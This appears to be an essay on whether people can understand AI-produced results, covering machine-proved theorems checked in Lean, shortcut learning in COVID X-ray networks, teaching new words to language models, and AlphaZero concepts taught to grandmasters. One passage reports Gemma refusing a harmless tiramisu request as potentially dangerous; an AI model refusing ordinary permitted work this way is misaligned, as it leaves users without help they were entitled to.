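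AI systems proved several famous results in this form in late 2026. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but under the conjecture this never lasts long, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than at the worst. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, with a Lean version ready the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

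The other case is a five-page paper that Anthropic released on 2 December, in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator T turns each vector in a space into another vector and respects sums and multiples. A subspace is invariant if T never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, but more than one, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero vector and the whole space, because it maps some line into itself. The problem is whether this remains true in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, if T is bounded and the subspace must be closed. A closed subspace contains the limits of its own sequences. Claude built a bounded operator with no such subspace.

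The problem is hard because the invariant subspace must be closed. Without that requirement, the answer would be an easy yes. Starting from any nonzero vector x, we can apply T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on. The finite linear combinations of these vectors form an invariant subspace, and they can't fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space because the list of vectors is only countable. But a closed subspace must also contain the limits of these combinations, and adding them may fill the whole space. With Claude's operator, this happens for every nonzero x.

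A proof can pass a kernel's check even if someone has formalised the wrong question. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its 16 Lean files, ran it through three separate checkers and then examined the statement. The auditors confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and not the more general Banach spaces, for which Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built counterexamples in the 1980s. When they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should, because the altered statement is false.

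Even if nobody understands a formal proof, someone has to understand the original problem well enough to check that the formal statement matches it. This check can be slow when many results arrive at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

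The invariant subspace problem also shows what a person can gain from a checker alone. In *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces*, Enflo (2023) had argued for the opposite answer, using a construction that he said had "many cases and choices to consider". A reader who can follow neither argument can still tell which one to believe, because three programs have checked Claude's. She knows that the answer is no, but she can't explain why.

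A Lean proof is also fully transparent. Anyone can inspect each of the 3,753 lines in Anthropic's files, and nothing in them is approximate. By Durán's first definition, a patient reader could have a justification from inside the algorithm's output, without relying on anyone's record, but she still might not see why the operator works.

### What mathematicians still had to do

The Fields Medalist William Thurston described this gap in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the computation. In his view,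 doubts about the proof had little to do with it.

He had learned the difference from his own career. As a young mathematician he proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual condensed style. Within a few years other people were leaving the field. He had given them results but not the way of thinking that produced them, and left them little they felt able to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into spreading his ideas, and others took them further.

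The 2026 releases recreated this problem on a larger scale. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the October proofs came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers of the rest couldn't see what the model had tried or why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published with the local smoothing proof, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as shepherds and organise groups to work out what the results mean.

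The public learned that the local smoothing proof relies on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. Specialists therefore know where to begin, but not how anyone could have thought of that equation or what else it might be good for. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported a Lean-checked proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on this hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. 杨 reports that OpenAI asked three experts to lead the study of that proof, including two who had proposed the hypothesis. Researchers now have to work out how much faster many computations could become, and finding usable algorithms will take a lot more work.

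An explanation came faster for the invariant subspace problem. Go Check Yourself reports that within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a self-contained walkthrough of Claude's construction, which couples blocks together. The walkthrough let specialists read why the blocks are coupled as they are, and perhaps try coupling them differently, though it made the theorem no more certain.

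In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 earlier papers. He had no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the new ideas in all of them if they came to understand those ideas. He allowed one exception, for anyone happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI models as well. That is a real possibility, and it would weaken the case for human understanding as a means to further results, but it would not help someone who wants to know why the theorem is true.

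### Understanding as skill

So far in this report, understanding has meant grasping why something is so. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) defends another kind, the ability to do things. By his definition, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly for her own goals, and deserves credit for acquiring those skills.

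The part about credit separates skills from mere abilities. Someone with sharp eyesight sees more detail but doesn't understand more as a result. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays does understand something, even if she can't explain her method, because she built the skill through deliberate practice and can control how she uses it. She doesn't need a correct theory either. Chemists who believed in phlogiston understood a good deal about burning in Stuart's sense, since they could reliably produce and measure its products.

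Stuart thinks AI systems can't have this understanding because they aren't responsible for what they do, but they can add to people's understanding as tools or as something like collaborators. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says any laboratory using it has some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold, because the program's abilities combine with the scientists' skills.

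That seems too generous. A laboratory that runs AlphaFold on a list of proteins may have learned only how to run AlphaFold. Stuart's definition provides a test, because it counts a skill as better developed if it still works when circumstances change. If the scientists can say which predictions to distrust, or alter a protein and get the shape they want, they have probably learned something about proteins too. Stuart says the skill is primarily with the tool and only derivatively with what people use it to study.

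For these proofs, his account helps describe the stages between knowing a theorem and understanding it. Someone who can run the Lean checker has a skill with Lean. A mathematician who uses the local smoothing theorem to prove something else has learned part of what can be done with it, even if she has never read its proof. One who can adapt Claude's blocks to build a different operator has the kind of command that Thurston wanted to pass on. Stuart argues that even grasping an explanation often requires such skills.

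With a trained network, people can be skilled at using the tool for much longer without understanding what it detects. An eye doctor could become very good at using a network that identifies sex from retinal photographs. She would know which cameras confuse it, which patients it gets wrong and when to retake the picture. She still might not know how men's and women's eyes differ, because she can learn how reliable the network is without learning which features of the photographs it uses.

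## What a faithful explanation of an accurate model shows about the world

An eye doctor with a perfectly accurate network, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it, might still not know how men's and women's eyes differ. Oh and Jin defend a general version of this claim. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now explain their models in order to learn about the world, and many assume that the step to the world is safe if the model is reliable enough and the explanation faithful enough. The argument against this is short:

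1. To measure reliability, researchers compare a model's outputs with outcomes in the world.
2. To measure faithfulness, they compare an explanation with the model.
3. A claim about a phenomenon's structure concerns its causes, its mechanism, or what would happen if something changed.
4. Neither comparison uses that structure as an input.
5. So no combination of the two scores, however high, can establish the structure.

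Step 4 is compatible with the way researchers sometimes test an explanation against the world, for example by checking whether a heat map marks the tumour that a radiologist has outlined. If the map misses the tumour, either the map is wrong or the network does not respond to tumours. Oh and Jin point out that such a check tests the map only if the network already tracks the disease.

They think the conclusion holds even for perfect models and perfect explanations, and they work up to that from an ordinary failure.

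### Letters in the corner of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To find out what such networks had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own in the same way, with images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at one American hospital, and the positive ones from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections.

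The networks did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images had the same problem, doing well on Spanish patients and badly on the others, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models generalised no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image.

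Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs. They also marked the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the small letters that show which side of the body is which. The style of these letters differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by editing X-rays and comparing each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size. These are the results for their example images, with the changes in log-odds converted into changes in the odds:

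| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the predicted odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a negative image's letters on a positive image | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Put a positive image's letters on a negative image | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

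The heat maps correctly showed that the networks used the letters. But a heat map marks letters and lungs in the same colours and doesn't show which is related to the disease. DeGrave and colleagues could tell because they knew where the images came from and where radiologists look for COVID-19.

### A cue that never fails

Testing on images from the Spanish hospitals revealed the reliance on letters because the link between letters and diagnosis didn't hold there. Other cues can persist across hospitals. Infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the image, and DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in positioning carried over from one dataset to the other. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even in new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19, a network could improve its score by recognising men. Good results in a new hospital may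 therefore still depend partly on cues unrelated to the lungs.

Oh and Jin consider the extreme case, in which positioning correlates with the disease in every group of patients anyone can test. A network that relies on the lungs and a network that relies on the shoulders will then make the same predictions and have the same record. Testing another group would make the problem visible, as it did with the letters, only if positioning failed as a cue there.

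A single patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person could settle the matter. By assumption, no such patient turns up, so a researcher has to create the case. She could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without moving the shoulders, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, she has to know something about the disease or the ward that she can't get from the network.

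The two networks have equally good records, and their explanations may be equally faithful, but one explanation marks the lungs and the other marks the shoulders. A radiologist who saw both would immediately reject the network that relies on shoulders, which she couldn't do from accuracy scores alone. This is roughly how DeGrave and colleagues found the positioning cue, and they conclude that hospitals shouldn't use such models without explainable AI. Oh and Jin can accept all this, since the radiologist is relying on her own knowledge of COVID-19. Someone studying sex differences in the retina has much less knowledge to rely on. If one heat map marked the optic disc and another marked the blood vessels, she might not know which to distrust.

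### Two ways to get the same answer

Oh and Jin think that a model can work differently from the phenomenon it models even if it uses no misleading cue and is right about every possible input.

If a plant opens 1 flower on its first day, 3 on the second, 5 on the third, and so on, the totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. One program finds the total by adding up each day's flowers. Another multiplies the number of days by itself. Both programs give the correct total every day. "It squares the number of days" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the second program, but it doesn't describe how the plant produces its flowers.

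The difference matters when something interferes. If frost kills the third day's five buds and leaves the rest alone, the total on the fifth day is 20. Someone who understands the adding program can work this out by dropping one number, but the squaring program has no step that corresponds to the third day.

Suppose two scientists each take their program's explanation as an account of the plant. One forms a true belief and the other a false one, although both programs have perfect scores. Oh and Jin conclude that the scientist with the true belief was lucky to have the right program, and that a belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge.

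The example also shows a limit to the argument. "Every possible input" here means every number of days, and the squaring program would get some answers wrong if the inputs included frosts. A model that correctly predicted the result of every intervention would have captured much of what Oh and Jin mean by structure, since they include what would happen under different conditions. Only the finer workings would remain hidden. But the argument holds for networks like those for the retina, pancreas and chest X-rays, which all learned from records of patients on whom nobody had intervened to see what would change.

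Astronomy provides a less artificial pair. Johannes Kepler's method for predicting a planet's path is to fit an ellipse to its earlier positions and continue along it. Isaac Newton's is to calculate the sun's pull. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt a short time, and GM a constant for the strength of the sun's gravity, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

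The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. For one planet and one sun, both methods give the same orbit, but only Newton's can be extended to include a second star passing by.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of method a network had learned. They trained it on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. Then they gave it a little extra training to output the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already relied on something like Newton's law. The forces it produced were inaccurate, and when the team searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. The test examines how the network adapts to a new task, not its internal workings,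 so it can't rule out that the network contained better information but didn't use it. Still, anyone who had trusted the network's forces because its orbits were accurate would have been wrong.

### Conclusions and candidates

Oh and Jin distinguish a strong and a weak reading of what explanations offer. On the strong reading, if a faithful explanation shows that a reliable network depends on some feature, the phenomenon depends on that feature too. This is a how-actually claim, and the argument rules it out unless there is further evidence. On the weak reading, the explanation only suggests how the phenomenon might work, and researchers then investigate that possibility.

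Even the weak reading needs support from outside the model. The letters in the corner of the X-rays predicted COVID-19 very well in the training data, but nobody would hypothesize that the disease put them there. According to Oh and Jin, a feature becomes a candidate if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested against the phenomenon.

The last of these conditions is easy to meet. The doctor with the retinal photographs meets it as soon as she thinks of measuring optic discs, and she would also meet it if she had chosen the disc at random. The practical question is whether hypotheses from explanations turn out to be true more often than those from experts or from chance, and a philosophical argument can't settle that.

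The argument also does not apply to associations. If a network tells the sexes apart using only the region around the disc, then that region contains information about sex, at least in photographs like the ones tested. An eye doctor could learn this from a faithful explanation of a reliable model. Similarly, the fictional researcher Laura's estimate of how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades is a claim about pupils, with a known margin of error. Oh and Jin exclude such regularities from what they call structure, so their conclusion is narrower than it sounds and covers only causes and mechanisms.

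### Does a model have to resemble what it predicts?

In the later work that treats machine learning models as toy models, Emily Sullivan rejects some philosophers' view that opaque models can't provide understanding because they are nothing like their targets. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like its subject than an ordinary photograph does, but it supports the same conclusions for anyone who knows how to turn the colours back. On this approach, a model needs a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. Sullivan thinks a network needs two translations. An explanation method turns its weights into features that people can recognise, such as pigmentation in a photograph of a mole, and then someone turns those features into a claim about moles.

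Oh and Jin regard this as a concession. If models can be useful without resembling their targets, nobody can infer the target's structure from the model's, and the second translation needs some other basis. The inverted photograph supports them, since people can interpret it only because they know what was done to the colours. Sullivan's own earlier point about link uncertainty supports much the same conclusion.

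In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) objects that most people who use neural networks don't have a key. Users of a traditional model agree on what its parts stand for and reason about those parts to reach conclusions about the world, while users of a network usually just read off the output. Kieval also thinks that methods for inspecting a network mainly explain the network's own activity.

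The philosopher Florian Boge, whose doubts Kieval takes up, distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned from the data. Either may be opaque, and researchers can investigate one without the other. In one of Boge's examples, physicists trained a network to detect signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated data. When they removed the information about the particle's mass, the network could do no better than guess for one version of the particle. The physicists could therefore tell that the network had relied on mass without examining how training had changed its weights.

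The physicists could do this because they already had the concept of mass and knew how to remove it. Boge worries that when a network finds something new, scientists may not have a concept for it and so may not know what to remove. Even once they know what a network has learned, Boge thinks they need further background knowledge to connect it to a mechanism, which is the same missing step that Oh and Jin identify.

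### Assumptions built into the model

Someone might try to supply the missing step in advance by designing a network that can represent only the right kind of structure. A faithful explanation of that network would then seem to describe the phenomenon as well.

Kieval makes the best case for this. He argues that when a network's design reflects what scientists know about a subject, they have "defeasible warrant" for thinking that it has learned something real, meaning a reason that later evidence could overturn. An off-the-shelf network offers weaker grounds. His example is AlphaFold2, the protein program, whose design pushes its estimates to respect the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from one amino acid to another can't be greater than the distance by way of a third. The example is modest, though, because the triangle inequality holds for any three points in space. Respecting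 it makes the predicted shapes more believable but doesn't indicate how a protein folds.

Oh and Jin reply that a built-in assumption is itself a claim about the phenomenon, which the scientist has only added earlier. They also say that it fixes the model only down to a certain level of detail. A designer can make a network calculate a force before a position, but the network may still calculate the force in a way that has no counterpart in nature. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify every detail, and there would be nothing left to discover.

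This overlooks designs that specify a little and leave a lot to be learned. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to planetary motion to find out why the earlier network had failed. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. After training, it had only a rough map of space, which made gravity hard to learn because gravity depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their networks then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted a network to the planet's most recent positions, it began to represent forces, as Newton did.

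A scientist who restricts the network to recent positions assumes only that what happens next depends on what is happening now. She assumes nothing about gravity, and the network learned the forces from the data. So Oh and Jin are right that the scientist has to supply an assumption, but the network can return something more specific than what she put in.

However, Liu and colleagues knew what to look for because they had simulated the orbits with Newton's law. A scientist in a new field wouldn't know whether to give her network a long history or a short one. She might get good predictions either way, and two faithful explanations that describe different structures.

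### The appeal to prediction

A reliabilist such as Juan Durán could say that a good record is enough to justify a belief. Oh and Jin agree when the belief is a prediction. A radiologist can be justified in believing that a patient has COVID-19 on the basis of a well-tested network's output. But the network was never tested on claims about how the disease works.

In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) make a more ambitious argument from prediction. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they borrow the argument that the success of science's predictions would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They think the best explanation for the success of systems such as AlphaFold2 is that these systems accurately represent critical aspects of their targets.

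This is plausible if the success extends to cases that differ from the training data in many ways. The X-ray networks did well on new images from familiar collections because of the lettering. The planetary network is a harder case because it predicted well in solar systems it hadn't seen. It had surely captured something real about the paths of planets, but not the law of gravity. Predictive success may show that a model represents some important aspect of its target without showing which one, and a scientist studying causes needs to know which.

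### How much of Oh's account survives

Oh's account of mediated understanding included empirical testing as one of its four elements from the start, and he wrote that patterns in a model only "tentatively suggest hypotheses". A reliable model and a faithful explanation were therefore never enough on their own, and the new argument is compatible with his account.

The paper with Jin is harder to reconcile with some of Oh's earlier statements in favour of the account. He had called explanations the "primary epistemic window into understanding complex phenomena". He and Jin describe a scientist who reads an explanation "as a window onto the phenomenon", and they say that she is mistaking a description of the model for evidence about the world. Oh had also likened explanations to readable models, but he and Jin now insist that a readable model is a model of the world, while an explanation is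 a model of a model.

The argument also shows that the most important part of bounded factivity is the last of Oh's requirements, that a scientist use the explanation to make predictions that could fail. Without such predictions, she could state exactly where the explanation departs from the network and still not know where the network departs from the phenomenon. Oh and Jin leave open what would count as good corroboration, so the narrower account depends on tests that nobody has yet specified.

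In the diabetes study, the success of the images of α-cells, δ-cells and nerve fibres suggests that they contain reliable information about who has diabetes, but not that the cells or nerves help to cause it. This casts doubt on Oh's description of the findings as "genuine contributions" to understanding how the disease develops.

The finding about fat cells is better supported, because it rests on measurements of the tissue itself. But tissue taken once from each patient could look the same whether fat near the islets damages them or diabetes causes fat to build up there. "Fat cells harm the islets" is therefore a how-possibly explanation. The extra connective tissue could likewise be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

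Every donor in the study was having pancreatic surgery. If one of these patterns appears only in people with a damaged pancreas, it could show up at both hospitals and in other surgical patients, just as positioning carried over from one set of X-rays to the other. The team adjusted for the underlying disease, but to rule out that possibility they would need tissue from people whose pancreas was otherwise healthy.

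## Whether people can learn concepts that only the machine had

Klein and colleagues could check their finding about fat cells because people already know what a fat cell is and can measure its distance from an islet. But a network may also depend on a pattern that nobody has named. Hewitt and colleagues expect this to be common, and give AlphaGo's strange 37th move as an example. They think people will have to invent words before they can understand AI.

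Much of the argument is about how general a word should be. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" fits everything and so gives a listener almost no information. The words that stay in use fall somewhere in between. A complete record of a network's computation is too specific, like the word for the chairs. A statement that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, will give up pieces for a better position is too general. It may be true, but it won't help anyone choose a move. A good word for a machine concept would apply to many positions and still rule out many others. It would also have to name something the learner can't yet do alone but could do with help.

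Some people expect larger models to end up with human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to altered inputs in ways nobody can make sense of, and that a machine better than any human must know how to do things people don't. But a machine can outperform people without using any concept they lack, as a pocket calculator does. Others want a complete map of a network's circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and the map wasn't enough to understand how the worm works.

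Hewitt and colleagues concede more to people who think existing words are enough. They accept that ordinary language might be able to describe any machine concept, though the description could be long and clumsy. A short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" combines into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to invent words, but the concession weakens the claim in their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If a page of plain English can convey what a network has learned, people can understand it with the words they have, and a new word saves them time.

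### Teaching a new word to a model

To try out the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added words to a language model's vocabulary. Inside such a model, each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the new word's list. They put the word, w, into a request x, and paired the request with a response they wanted, y₊, and one they didn't, y₋. Training then looks for the embedding of w that minimises

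the average of L(x, y₊, y₋) over all the examples

where the loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give the wanted response and less likely to give the other. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent from the request.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. With "ensure", Google's model Gemma never kept to limits of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the questions tested, but it often did with the new word. Another new word asked for variety. When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it favours 5 and 7, so even a hundred guesses find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

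Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine, but a third was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and Hewitt and colleagues trained the word on the best and worst of them. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused, treating the request as potentially dangerous. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. A person can learn from reading the answers that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language than to refusals, but ordinary English can express this.

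Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant, which nobody had trained it to say. A second model condensed the replies into a description of each word, and the researchers put that description into the request in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, which gives some support to the view that existing words are enough.

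However, this test checks whether a description works on a machine, not whether a person would understand it. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. No reader would guess that "lack" meant this to the two models. The description for wrong answers is nearly as unhelpful. It made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but its instructions were to be "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused", or to reply with a random string of characters. A person reading it could easily miss that the concept was simply being wrong.

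Almost all of these concepts already had names. The word that came closest to naming a machine-only concept referred to answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples to imitate instead. The researchers didn't test whether a person could learn to recognise such answers.

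Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions, using a different model. These are the shares of the gap that each closed:

| | Short answers | Answers for schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

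Plain English did as well as the new words on one concept and better on the other. The bottom row also gives some reason to doubt that new words will combine as "house" and "boat" do, though Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations. The comparison isn't a fair test of the main claim, because English already has good words for both concepts.

A fair test would need to teach a person a concept that has no name. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing the learner by showing her new cases and measuring how often she correctly predicts the machine's output. The best-known experiment of roughly this kind used chess.

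### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, and to teach them to some of the world's best players. They treated a concept as a direction in the activations of a layer of AlphaZero's network, written as a vector v with one entry for each unit in the layer.

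To find v, they used the program's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible sequences of moves and settles on one. At each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations along the chosen sequence and z⁻ₜ its activations along a rejected one. If some idea motivated the choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen sequence. So they looked for the v that minimises

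|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. (If the idea is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) The sum being minimised is called the L1 norm, and making it small tends to set most entries to zero. A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version also has to ask for some gap between the two sides.

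Suppose a layer has three units, and at two steps the chosen sequence's activations exceed the rejected one's by (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Both v = (0, 1, 1) and v = (0.5, 0, 0) give a gap of 1 at each step. Their L1 norms are 2 and 0.5, so the method picks the second, which uses only the first unit. Schut and colleagues also added rejected sequences that branch off later in the plan, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

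This produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. For comparison, another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

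The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, and reduced each set of activations to a list of basic patterns. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the same number of patterns from the human games, for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

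The novelty filter shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but this doesn't prove that the idea is new to people. A player may know an idea and rarely get to use it. The filter also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent the human games, and the network might not capture what the players were thinking about.

### Four champions take a test

The four players were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each got three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles per concept in each of three stages. The players first looked for the best move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles along with the sequences AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were split randomly between the first and last stages, and nobody told the players which ones shared a concept. Counting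 the repeats in the middle stage, each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be in a lost position if the pawn had not moved there.

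In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, and called the pawn move "not natural". Other comments were "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot". One player found the positions "very complicated" even for someone at that level.

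Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but that description could fit a lot of good chess.

### Chance, practice and the missing control

All four players improved, but with so few people this isn't very surprising. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have got better one time in 16. The first player also accounts for almost half of the total gain. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could plausibly be luck.

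The results for individual concepts are slightly better evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With that average, results this uneven can't have a standard error below about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. The gain probably isn't pure chance, but it is much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

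It is harder to tell what the players learned. After an hour or two of watching AlphaZero reject obvious moves, they may have learned to distrust such moves in general rather than learned new concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for surprising ideas. That may be true, but these players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so they could still have learned to look harder.

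A control group would have helped. When the student was a program, the researchers compared training on a concept with training on random positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. With so few champions available, they could have used each player as his or her own control by teaching two concepts, holding back two, and testing all four. If scores had risen equally on the concepts they held back, that would have shown that the players had learned to look for odd moves rather than the concepts. The researchers could also have mixed in positions where the natural move was best, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get those wrong.

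The study is presented as a proof of concept, which is fair. Its results make it likely that top players can learn something from positions chosen this way. It is still unclear whether they learned thirteen separate ideas or one general habit.

### Strategies that spread from machines to people

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as showing that human players improved because of the unusual moves of superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another, so that a single move can affect fights all over the board. Since 2016, professional games have had more tension than before, close to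 the level of a strong Go program.

The title gives AI more credit than the data can support. Tension began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat a top professional, although it rose fastest between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues point out that weaker Go programs were already improving in 2008. But they only observed games, had no group of professionals who never saw an engine, and did not test what players had learned. A professional could play tenser games because she understands why engines leave fights unresolved, or because she has memorised openings that lead to such positions.

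Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a controlled experiment of the kind the chess and Go studies lack. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves between linked positions, gaining or losing points on each link. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People strongly dislike accepting such losses, but a simple learning program found the strategy within five minutes, after practising on 1,000 of these puzzles.

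The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. From the second generation on, people saw the scores of some players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then solved new puzzles. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

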